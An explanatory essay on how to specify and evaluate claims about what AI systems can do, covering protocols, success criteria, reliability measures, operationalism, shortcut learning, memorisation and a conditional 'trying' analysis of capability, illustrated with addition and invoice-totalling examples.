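# How to specify and evaluate claims about what AI systems can do

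## What a capability claim says and the two questions behind it

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do something, such as add integers, write working software or pass a bar examination. Developers and regulators rely on such claims to decide whether a system is safe to release, and firms rely on them to decide which tasks to automate. The evidence usually comes from a capability evaluation, in which researchers give the system a set of tasks and score what it produces. Evaluations now carry legal weight too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks, the most common kind of test.

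The capability term in a capability claim is the phrase after "can". People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about a claim even when its term is as plain as "add integers".

### One set of results, two verdicts

One capability claim is that GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, can add integers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave this model and nine others 220 problems: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three models made errors only when adding numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its right ones, so a user would have had no warning.

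Imagine a bookkeeper and a mathematician who both accept these figures. The bookkeeper concludes that the model can add, because her totals run to eight digits and the model made no errors on sums shorter than 300 digits. The mathematician disagrees because addition is a rule that fixes an answer for every pair of integers, however long. He thinks a system that departs from the rule on long numbers is doing something else that usually gives the same answers. More testing might not settle their disagreement, since they may already expect the same answers from the model on every future sum.

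The bookkeeper's business partner disagrees with her in another way. He accepts that "can add" means getting the firm's totals right, but he suspects that the model will make mistakes when the figures come from scanned invoices. They could settle this by testing the model on scanned invoices.

The partner asked a predictive question, whether this system will succeed on these items under these conditions. The mathematician asked what the capability term means, so that people can apply it to other systems and tasks.

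Answering one question can leave the other open. Suppose a program stores the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of positive two-digit integers and looks up the answer on request. Anyone can check the whole table and know what the program will return for each pair. Whether the program can *add* two-digit integers is still open, because it depends on whether "add" covers looking up stored sums. Now suppose everyone agrees to say "can add integers" only of a system that returns the correct sum for every pair of integers of any length. The meaning is then precise, but we still don't know what an untested system will return for 23 + 34.

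Mohsenvand's own system is a real case of the first kind. A small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B with some added weights, is shown three cells of a drawn worksheet at a time and produces a digit, a carry and the next operation. An ordinary program writes these down and moves the view along, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. The model can therefore receive only 2,446 different views across all its arithmetic procedures, 242 of them for addition. Mohsenvand checked every one, and proved in the proof checker Lean that a model correct on those views is correct on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program works correctly. This is a far stronger answer to the predictive question than a score of 217 out of 220. The mathematician could still deny that the *model* adds, and say that it reads columns while the model and the program together do the addition.

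Ordinary testing cannot provide such a guarantee for most language models. They write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought), and each step can depend on all the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proves that in this setting no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer run.

### Why more data does not fix the meaning

The philosopher Saul Kripke used addition to make a related point about words. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply his argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they fit a function called "quus" equally well. Quus matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past answers therefore don't settle whether 68 + 57 should come to 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues infer that success on a finite set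 of items does not by itself show that a model has acquired the rule.

Part of this is an ordinary problem of prediction, since one more test would distinguish plus from that particular rival. But Kripke was asking what makes "plus" refer to addition in the first place, and that question also applies to capability terms. Evaluators who have agreed about every system so far may have been using "can add" in different senses, and may discover this only when they test an unusual system. Kripke's answer was that a community's continuing practice of correction determines the right way to extend a word to new cases. That practice is well settled for sums, where nobody seriously disputes the answer 125, but much less settled for what a system must do with sums to count as able to add.

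Researchers ask for different things. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 leading models for more than correct sums. They checked whether A + B and B + A got the same answer, whether performance held up when arbitrary symbols replaced the digits (Y for 7, say), and how accuracy changed with the length of the numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) is about whether the process inside the model resembles the schoolroom procedure of adding digit by digit with carries or a collection of pattern-matching shortcuts. Both studies address nearly all of what the mathematician wants to know, though the bookkeeper could reasonably ignore them.

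A word like "reasoning" leaves much more room for dispute. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) discusses an influential paper on chain of thought in which "reasoning" corresponds to producing intermediate text before the answer. That paper left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but its title said that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this double use lets researchers and companies benefit from a word's everyday associations and retreat to the technical sense when challenged. Their argument does not require any intent to deceive. Even readers who doubt how much of this is strategic can accept that a score for "reasoning" has no definite bearing on the claim that a system can reason until someone has picked a sense.

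### The parts of an evaluation

Both questions enter an evaluation at particular points, which are easiest to see by following a test from start to finish. Addition is again a clear example. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models current in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They began with a capability term, "adding two numbers". They then chose an operationalisation, the test items and success criterion that stand in for the term. Each item was a random pair of positive integers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 pairs at each length and 10,000 in all. Only the exact sum counted as correct. This operationalisation narrows the term a good deal, since it leaves out negative numbers, sums of more than two numbers and pairs of unequal length. Construct validity is how well an operationalisation measures what its name suggests.

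Before presenting an item to a system, an evaluator has to settle the background conditions, which are everything in the test besides the item itself, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools, the time and the number of attempts. Bie and colleagues put every pair of numbers into the same short prompt, which asked for the sum and told the model to write just the answer. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution. Its accuracy without code execution dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, as did every other model's. When it could execute code, it usually wrote a short script and did far better, though it still failed when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

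Gemini with code execution can be treated as a different system or as the same system under different conditions. The choice is partly a matter of convention, so the evaluator has to state it. Carro and colleagues therefore list the system's identity and its operating context as separate things to report. The effect of changing the conditions can also be hard to predict. Chain of thought generally helps with arithmetic, but in Mohsenvand's comparison the unmodified Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without it and 3 with it.

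The system then produces an output, and the evaluator applies the success criterion, the rule for marking an output right or wrong. Bie and colleagues removed commas and looked for a string of digits that matched the correct sum exactly. If the sum was 1234, a reply that first suggested 1234 and then settled on 9999 passed, while "1 234", with a space, failed. Their bookkeeping was lenient in one place and strict in another, and a different team could defend different choices. (An accounts department would presumably want the hesitant reply marked wrong.)

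The last part is the score, which combines the marks. Here, it is the share of correct answers at each length. An overall average would hide that GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three before the model processes them.

Evaluators infer capability from a score, often without stating the inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. A plain average counts every item as equally informative. Other statistical models, drawn from educational testing, can treat some items as more informative about ability than others, so two systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. The systems' answers are the same under either method, so the difference comes from what the evaluator took "capability"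 to be.

Three more terms come up often. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare systems on the same questions. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, so that a right answer may come from memory. This is a risk with published exam questions but very little risk with sums of random 50-digit numbers. Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a system performs best.

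Bie and colleagues did a little elicitation by trying several other prompts, but none raised accuracy significantly. They added that wording ought to make little difference to an intelligent system, provided the request is clear. That remark is a view about what a capability claim means, since it counts sensitivity to wording against the system. An evaluator who searches for the best prompt instead treats that sensitivity as an obstacle to measuring the ability.

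### General and deployment-specific ability

Philosophers of action have dealt with similar ambiguities in talk about people. The usual example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), is a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but still has the general ability to serve. The philosopher Simon Kittle also distinguishes abilities by range. Some hold across many circumstances and others in only a few, like that of a player who can serve only on a well-kept court with almost no wind. *Abilities* reserves the word "ability" for agents, but these distinctions are useful for AI systems whether or not they are agents.

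For evaluation, the most important contrast is between general ability, which holds across a wide range of circumstances, and deployment-specific ability, which means being able to succeed on the items and under the conditions of one particular use.

An example from the philosophy of machine learning shows how much these can differ. Kevin works for an auctioneer, telling Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He scores very well, but only because he has seen all of these vases before and remembers their labels. His score is no evidence that he could judge an unfamiliar vase, and he could not, so he lacks the general ability. But if the auctioneer only ever handles vases that Kevin has already seen, he will keep getting them right, and his employer will get what he pays for. A model that answers from contaminated data is in much the same position. Its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it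 will handle new questions, but it may work well at a help desk where customers choose from a fixed menu of questions it has already seen.

Someone can also have a general ability but be unable to use it in a particular situation. An expert in Ming glazes keeps her expertise in a room too dark to see them, but she can't help the auctioneer there.

This distinction resolves much of the disagreement over GPT-6.1 Sol. The bookkeeper was asking about a deployment-specific ability, and the mathematician about a general one with no upper limit on length. The distinction doesn't settle how wide a range a general ability must cover, or whether Kevin, even inside the auction house, detects forgeries or only recognises vases.

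There are four competing views of what a capability claim should say. The first is that it should name a system, a task and conditions. The second is that a system can do what it would do if it tried. The third is that a capability is a level on a general scale. The fourth is that a capability word gets its meaning from its relations to other such words. These views differ on four questions: what past successes show about future ones, whether testing the parts of a task is enough to establish whether a system can do the whole task, whether test results carry over to where the system is used, and whether one capability word can mean the same for every system.

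## The view that a claim should name a system, a task and conditions

The bookkeeper and her partner would have to agree on which model to test, which invoices to use and how many mistakes to allow before a test could settle their argument about scanned invoices. Supporters of the first view think every capability claim should specify such details. They consider "this system can do X" incomplete without a protocol, a written description of the test detailed enough for another team to repeat it.

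The main attraction of naming a system, a task and conditions is that people can check the claim. Anyone who doubts it can rerun the test, and if the result differs, the claim was wrong. A bare statement that a model "can reason" doesn't specify a test to run.

A protocol can also end a dispute, provided both sides accept it beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with the breadth of human abilities) by whether they could settle an argument about a particular system. A definition rates highly if it includes a reproducible test, a pass mark fixed in advance, a stated standard of comparison and a record of later revisions. It rates badly if people can change the tasks or the pass mark afterwards without recording the change. These rules prevent a company from picking the tasks its model happens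 to do well and a sceptic from adding a harder condition once the model has passed.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) prefers protocols for a different reason. Words like "intelligence" can bring assumptions from biology into the study of AI, and several incompatible explanations of a model's inner workings may fit the same outputs. He therefore defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol" and restricts his claims to measurements of that kind.

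This view is stricter than common practice. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, treating a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. A supporter of the protocol view would report only the score, the problems and the conditions.

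### Four recent definitions

Researchers who tie capability to performance do so in different ways. Hoscilowicz asks only what the system does under the protocol in force.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, look for a stable pattern of behaviour over a "capability slice", a group of test items that are alike in the information the system works from, the type of task, the operations that lead to the answer, and the required form of the answer. They think a single item is too little evidence, because a failure may come from an ambiguous question or an unlucky run. They also think a whole benchmark is too broad, because it can mix factual recall with multi-step reasoning, and two models with the same score may fail on different problems.

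Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) average a system's performance over a range of questions and prompts. They count a capability as present if the average stays significantly above a baseline, even after minor rewording. They call it latent if it is not present in this sense but prompting or intervening on the model's internal activations can bring it out. They call it absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

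*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability one problem at a time, using the probability that a model succeeds on a single attempt. A problem is "feasible" for a model if that probability is at least 0.125, because the model would then average at least one correct answer in eight attempts. If the probability is below about 0.023, the problem belongs to the "null set", which Wang and colleagues treat as incapability. They derive that figure from what 128 failures in a row would show. Problems in between are "transitional".

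An imaginary model that totals invoices shows how much these definitions differ. When the prompt asks for "the total", the model is right on 95% of attempts at any printed invoice and 5% of attempts at any handwritten one. When the prompt asks for "the sum", the rate for printed invoices drops to 30% and the rate for handwritten ones stays at 5%.

| Definition | Can it total printed invoices? | Can it total handwritten invoices? |
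|---|---|---|
| Hoscilowicz | 95% under one protocol, 30% under the other | 5% under both |
| Li and colleagues | Yes when asked for "the total"; the drop for "the sum" needs diagnosis | No |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Only latently, because a small rewording undoes it | Yes, if the baseline is the rate for guessing |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, under either wording | Neither yes nor no |

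The strangest entry is the "yes" for handwritten invoices. The 5% success rate is well above the baseline, because guessing almost never produces the right total, and it holds steady when the request is reworded. A higher baseline would reverse the verdict. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the verdicts differ because the definitions differ in how they treat wording and how often the model must succeed. A fully specified claim states both.

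### System, items, conditions and success criterion

A product name is rarely enough to identify the system, since a developer can replace the model behind it. Even with a fixed version, it isn't obvious which parts count as the model. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words and pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Generating text also requires software that splits text into tokens and a procedure that uses the scores to choose the next token. Commercial products often add hidden instructions, content filters and tools.

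One rule from the philosophy of machine learning is that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model counts as part of the model, and whatever they vary is a background condition. Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, so under this rule code execution was a background condition. If every evaluator had always left it on, it would have been part of the model. The rule also explains why it can make sense to treat a system of many linked calls to a language model as a new model.

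The boundary can therefore move. If no outside evaluator can switch off a company's content filter, the filter counts as part of the model until the company runs one evaluation without it. Supporters of the rule can accept this, because they too treat the boundary as largely a convention. But readers can't be expected to know every evaluation that anyone has run, so a claim should list what the system includes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports each score for a combination of model and scaffold, the software around the model that lets it act as an agent.

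The claim also has to specify which items it covers and how the evaluators chose them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a low rating for breadth to any definition that lets someone select the tasks when making the claim. For an invoice reader, a random sample of last month's invoices would be enough. Choosing a sample is harder for an agent that takes open-ended requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from the classical engineering definition of reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. That definition assumes a known distribution of demands, and AI agents have no fixed one. An evaluator can still name a sample of requests, but users may ask for something else.

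The claim must also state the background conditions, since they can substantially affect the results. Engineers often specify a range instead of a single setting. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls this the operational envelope, and requires a reliability claim to come with an envelope, a definition of failure and documented evidence. A range is also more useful to the bookkeeper, who can check whether her scanner falls within, for example, 200 to 600 dots per inch.

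The success criterion can change what a score seems to show. Li and colleagues gave a model further training and saw its score on BBH, a benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, fall by nearly half to 25.14. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training setup had removed the signal that teaches a model when to stop. With the fault repaired and the same training data, the score rose to 66.44. This is a good case for the protocol view, because the score of 25.14 was accurate under that scoring rule, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that the model reasoned worse than before.

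If a test gives partial credit, the criterion also needs a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, set its pass mark at 0.75 and ranked models by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts. Moving the pass mark to 0.70 or 0.80 made little difference to the ranking. At 0.90, the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.74, so roughly one in eight pairs of models had changed order.

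### Required reliability and the number of attempts

A claim should say how often the system must succeed and how many attempts it gets. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the probability that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, respectively, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains.

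A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, because the probability that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding on ten independent attempts in a row. Someone who saw the 92% and 35% figures without knowing the conditions would probably choose the less reliable system.

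Which figure matters depends largely on whether someone can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows when an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so a 5% success rate may be enough if the hacker can easily try again without being noticed. At the same rate, fifty attempts at one invoice would give the bookkeeper fifty totals, of which two or three were right, and she would have to add up the invoice herself to find them.

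The threshold that Wang and colleagues chose also looks weak from her perspective. At a success rate of exactly 12.5%, eight attempts produce one correct answer on average, but all eight fail about 34% of the time.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If a model reads the same smudged 7 as a 1 every time, fifty attempts are no better than one. When failures on an item cluster like this, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is higher.

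Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty causes a similar error. Two models might both succeed on 50% of attempts overall, though the first has a 50% chance on every task and the second always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Given ten attempts per task, the first will solve about 99.9% of tasks at least once and about 0.1% all ten times. The second will score 50% on both measures. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each problem separately and average the results.

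An overall average can hide how reliably a system does particular tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated rate for succeeding on all 20 attempts was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, and second on all 20, with 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, its rate for 20 straight successes would have been about 0.002%. It must therefore succeed almost every time on many tasks and much less often on others, and a firm would want to know which tasks are in each group.

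The labels researchers give these measures can bring back the ambiguity. *SWE Atlas* treats success on at least one of three attempts as "capability" and success on all three as "reliability", and many models' scores are two to three times lower on the second measure. A model that fails two of its three attempts therefore still counts as having the capability. That suits someone looking for what a model might occasionally do, but a customer who hears that the model "can" fix her software will expect it to succeed more often.

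*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that at-least-one success describes repeated attempts by the current model, and doesn't predict or limit what further training could achieve. It therefore doesn't measure hidden potential. Even if every attempt fails, the probability of success may still be above zero.

### A vague claim rewritten

The last field is the comparison group. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* observes that, on many benchmarks, models have been called "superhuman" for beating the average accuracy of the people who answered the same questions. Those people may not have been specialists or had specialists' tools. A claim with an absolute pass mark can omit the comparison group, but a claim that a system is "as good as a bookkeeper" requires a comparison with actual bookkeepers working under stated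 conditions.

Suppose a salesman tells the firm that his model "can handle your invoices". A full specification might look like this.

| Field | Specification |
|---|---|
| System and version | The model's release of 2 November 2026, with the vendor's standard instructions and filters and a calculator tool |
| Items | 400 invoices, drawn at random from all printed invoices the firm received in October 2026 |
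| Conditions | Scans at 200 to 600 dots per inch; one fixed prompt, attached to the claim; two minutes per attempt; no human help |
| Success criterion | The final total matches the checked ledger to the cent; a reply that leaves two different totals standing fails |
| Number of attempts | Three per invoice, each in a fresh session, and all three must succeed |
| Required reliability | At least 97% of the invoices |
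| Comparison group | The firm's two bookkeepers, who total the same scans once each with a calculator; the model's error rate on single attempts must be no higher than theirs |

This is a demanding claim. If the invoices were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would need to be right on about 99% of single attempts, since 0.99³ is about 0.97.

The partner may complain that the sample has no handwritten invoices, but that calls for a second claim, which he can specify in the same way. Once he and the salesman have seen the results for the 400 printed invoices, they can't reasonably disagree about whether the model met the standard.

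### Does every test define a new capability?

The firm already has totals for its October invoices and wants to know about next year's, so a claim that covers only the test would be useless to it. This is a version of the classic objection to operationalism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it.

The doctrine goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Existing gauges broke down at these pressures, so he had to devise new ways of measuring them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, two sets of operations give two concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. Even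 measuring a moving streetcar with a metre stick raises new questions, such as whether it matters how the measurer jumps aboard, and only experiment can answer them. Bridgman regarded any statement about untested conditions as an extrapolation that future experiments would have to justify.

Applied strictly to AI, operationalism would make "can total invoices" mean passing the test in the table. A new prompt or a different batch of invoices would define a new capability. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly and prevent scientists from giving a simple, unified account of what they observe. The firm would have to treat success on October's invoices and success on November's as separate capabilities, with nothing in the definitions to connect them.

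Strict operationalism defines a concept by the test used to measure it. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that this makes every test valid automatically, because nobody can ask whether the test measures the right thing. Under this definition, a "reasoning" test made up entirely of spelling questions would be a valid test of reasoning.

Bridgman partly answered this objection by allowing scientists to keep one name for two measurements if the results agree, within experimental error, wherever both methods apply. Evaluators could do the same by giving several systems both an old and a new invoice test and keeping one name while the results match. Bridgman considered such agreement only a practical justification for keeping the name, since two unrelated quantities might happen to agree.

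The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how everyday experience can provide a further check on a new scale, even when no better instrument exists. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood had kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass, so he measured their temperature by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale began above the range of mercury thermometers. He later connected the two through the expansion of silver, and arrived at 21,877°F for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to some of Wedgwood's results. Chemists knew from working with fires and crucibles that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, and neither the extra fuel nor the stronger draught could account for the large rise in temperature that Wedgwood's scale implied between those two points.

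The bookkeeper has similar resources, because she reconciles her accounts with suppliers' statements every month. If the model passed its test and the accounts then stopped balancing, she would have good reason to doubt that the test measured what she cared about. She also uses the word "total" outside the test, so she can learn from those uses that the test is a poor one.

This reply works only if supporters of the protocol view stop treating the protocol as the whole meaning of the capability term. Many psychologists had made the same change by the 1950s, treating operational definitions as provisional research tools. On this more modest view, a protocol specifies what a particular claim commits its author to. That success under one protocol predicts success under another is a hypothesis that further tests can support or refute. Hempel's endless list of concepts becomes a long list of test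 reports, which is inconvenient but doesn't harm inference.

The modest view works well for the predictive question but helps little with the question of meaning. Someone could fill in all seven fields for the spelling test accurately and completely, and still call the result "reasoning". The bookkeeper can manage without more guidance because she can use her own invoices to decide what to test. A regulator who has to decide whether two very different systems can both "reason" has no comparable set of tasks to work from, and needs another basis for deciding which tests count as tests of reasoning.

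## The view that a system can do what it would do if it tried

Supporters of the second view think a system can do something if it would succeed when it tried, given suitable conditions. They think the word "can" should take account of the ways a test result may mislead. Suppose the invoice model fails the test that its salesman agreed to. It may be bad at totalling invoices, or the scans may have been too faint. If the model passes, it may have worked out the totals or seen those invoices before.

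### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity such as knowledge of grammar, from performance, how someone uses that capacity on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar.

Language models can also fail for reasons of this kind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that make mistakes about the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to its letters. This limitation is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The paper concludes that we may still credit a system with a capacity after it fails, provided something else explains the failure better than a lack of that capacity.

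A test's answer format can also prevent a system from showing what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be unable to reply in the required format, but it may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

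A developer could blame the conditions for every failure. Anyone who uses the distinction needs rules for which failures to excuse and which successes to discount.

### Success by coincidence

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied how BERT, a leading language model at the time, performed natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored well on MNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was using a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut correctly finds that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it would also find, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing.

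The shortcut was easy to learn, because 2,158 of MNLI's training examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a new test of 30,000 examples. In half of them, this shortcut or one of two related ones gave the wrong answer. BERT and three other models were almost always right when the shortcuts worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the shortcuts failed. Guessing would have given 50%. When the only change was that the subject and object had swapped places, BERT got every example wrong.

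Earlier research had found that BERT could track subjects and objects well enough to make verbs agree with them. McCoy and colleagues therefore put much of the blame on the training data. Later work supports them. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on examples where word overlap was misleading. Training designed to discourage shortcuts raised the score on the misleading examples to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs, and lowered the MNLI score by less than one point.

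Stronger models seem to depend less on such shortcuts. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, also has a word-overlap shortcut, and a simple rule that used it scored 71.8%. On items where the shortcut couldn't help, GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, so the shortcut had masked part of the difference between them.

Memorisation is another way to succeed by coincidence, but its role is easy to overstate. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Tübingen pairs, a dataset of 108 pairs of variables such as an abalone's age and the weight of its shell. GPT-4 correctly identified which variable affects the other 97% of the time. The researchers then gave it the start of each row and asked for the rest. It filled in 61% of the missing cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without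 error, so it had clearly seen the data.

But Kıcıman and colleagues also collected 67 new pairs from books published after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 got 98.5% of them right. Memory of the dataset therefore can't explain most of its success, though it could still have recalled relevant facts, such as how temperature affects batteries. *Causal Parrots* (2023) denies that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs implies an ability to infer causes, especially when the model hasn't used the measurements. Kıcıman and colleagues agree that GPT-4 worked from the names of the variables, and they leave open whether this is true causal reasoning. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what "causal reasoning" means.

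### The Codex definition

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers needed a definition of capability to show that their code-writing model, Codex, sometimes wrote worse code than it could. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little.

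The researchers took the results with good examples as evidence of what Codex was capable of. On their definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. They gave two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it (giving it further training) on far less data than it originally learned from, by altering its internals, or by some other method that draws on capacities it already has.
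- The model is capable of some other task that we know it could not do without doing this one.

The definition allows for poor conditions, but both parts are hard to apply. For the first, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has brought out a capacity or added one. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't count abilities that take training to bring out, so a model that learns to total handwritten invoices from 200 examples might have had a latent capability under the OpenAI definition but not under theirs.

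The second condition faces the objection that doing arithmetic is different from outputting the result. Imagine a model that can always say whether an invoice exceeds the firm's spending limit. It seems that the model must be totalling the invoice, but if the part of the network that computes the sum has no route to the output, the model might be unable to print the total when asked. People similarly follow rules of grammar that they can't state. The model might also compare the invoice with the limit without ever computing an exact total. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't easily rule this out. To know that one task requires another, the evaluator usually has to know something about how the model works.

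The Codex researchers also recognized that faulty examples might have confused the model, leaving it unable to write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely, because the public code that Codex learned from contains many similar bugs. But to support their conclusion, they still needed a way to distinguish a model that was trying to write good code and failing from one that was doing something other than trying.

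### The conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin try to define capability. They begin with the definition they think most researchers already use, which they call the "orthodox" analysis. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test items. Failure with one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because another prompt may work.

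The orthodox analysis attributes abilities to systems that lack them. Suppose an evaluator works out each sum in advance and puts the answer in the prompt, such as "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" For 24 + 34, the evaluator changes 57 to 58, and so on. A model that can only copy numbers will get every sum right. It reliably succeeds under these background conditions, so the orthodox analysis implies that it can add.

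Harding and Sharadin therefore borrow an idea from the philosophy of action, that people can do what they would do if they tried. Their definition, slightly simplified, is:

> A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test items whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing the task.

When an output meets the "if" clause, they say that the model "tries". They use the word as shorthand, without assuming that models have intentions or a will. Saying that a model is trying to add means that adding explains its outputs better than any alternative, such as copying, multiplying or producing random numbers.

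An explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what would happen if things were different. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test. A model's output is directed at a task if it changes in response to input changes that matter to the task, but not in response to other input changes.

Replacing 23 with 24 in "23 + 34" changes the sum, but replacing "+" with "plus" does not. The table compares an ordinary prompt with two that produce the right answer by accident.

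| Prompt | First output | Replace 23 with 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Is it trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| The same question after an instruction to output 57 whatever is asked | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, because the output ignores the numbers |
| The same question after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | 57 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No, because the output varies when the sum does not |

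An evaluator can confirm the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only following the instruction to output 57, changing that number to 61 should change the output to 61.

A model can also try and fail. If it answered 56 to 23 + 34 however the question was worded, and 57 to 24 + 34, it would pass both parts of the test while getting both sums wrong. Those errors would be evidence against its ability to add, whereas the 57 it produced on instruction would not be evidence either way.

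The program described at the start, which looks up the sums of two-digit integers, also passes the test, provided it can read the question in different wordings. Harding and Sharadin accept this sort of result. They think that if Kevin, the auctioneer's assistant, had memorised *every* Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. On their view, memorisation is a problem only when it doesn't cover every case.

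### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin's definition leads to a procedure:

1. Choose an operationalisation of the task and generate many test items.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every item through the model and record the output.
4. Use a test fixed in advance to decide whether each output was an attempt at the task, and discard those that were not.
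5. Check the success rate among the remaining outputs. If it is reliably high under at least one set of conditions, the model can do the task. If there are no such conditions, it can't.

Here are some invented results for a model that answers 200 addition questions under four prompts.

| Prompt | Correct outputs | Attempts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 171 | 180 | 171 (95%) |
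| The question, with a request to work step by step | 188 | 190 | 188 (99%) |
| The question, with the answer supplied | 200 | 0 | None |
| A request for a poem about the sum | 6 | 6 | 6 (100%) |

The prompt that supplies the answer has the highest raw score, but it doesn't show that the model can add, because the output stays the same when the evaluator changes the question but not the supplied answer. Of the remaining prompts, the poem has the highest success rate, but six attempts are too few to rely on, and Harding and Sharadin warn against judging an ability from a narrow range of attempts. The step-by-step prompt therefore provides the best evidence that the model can add.

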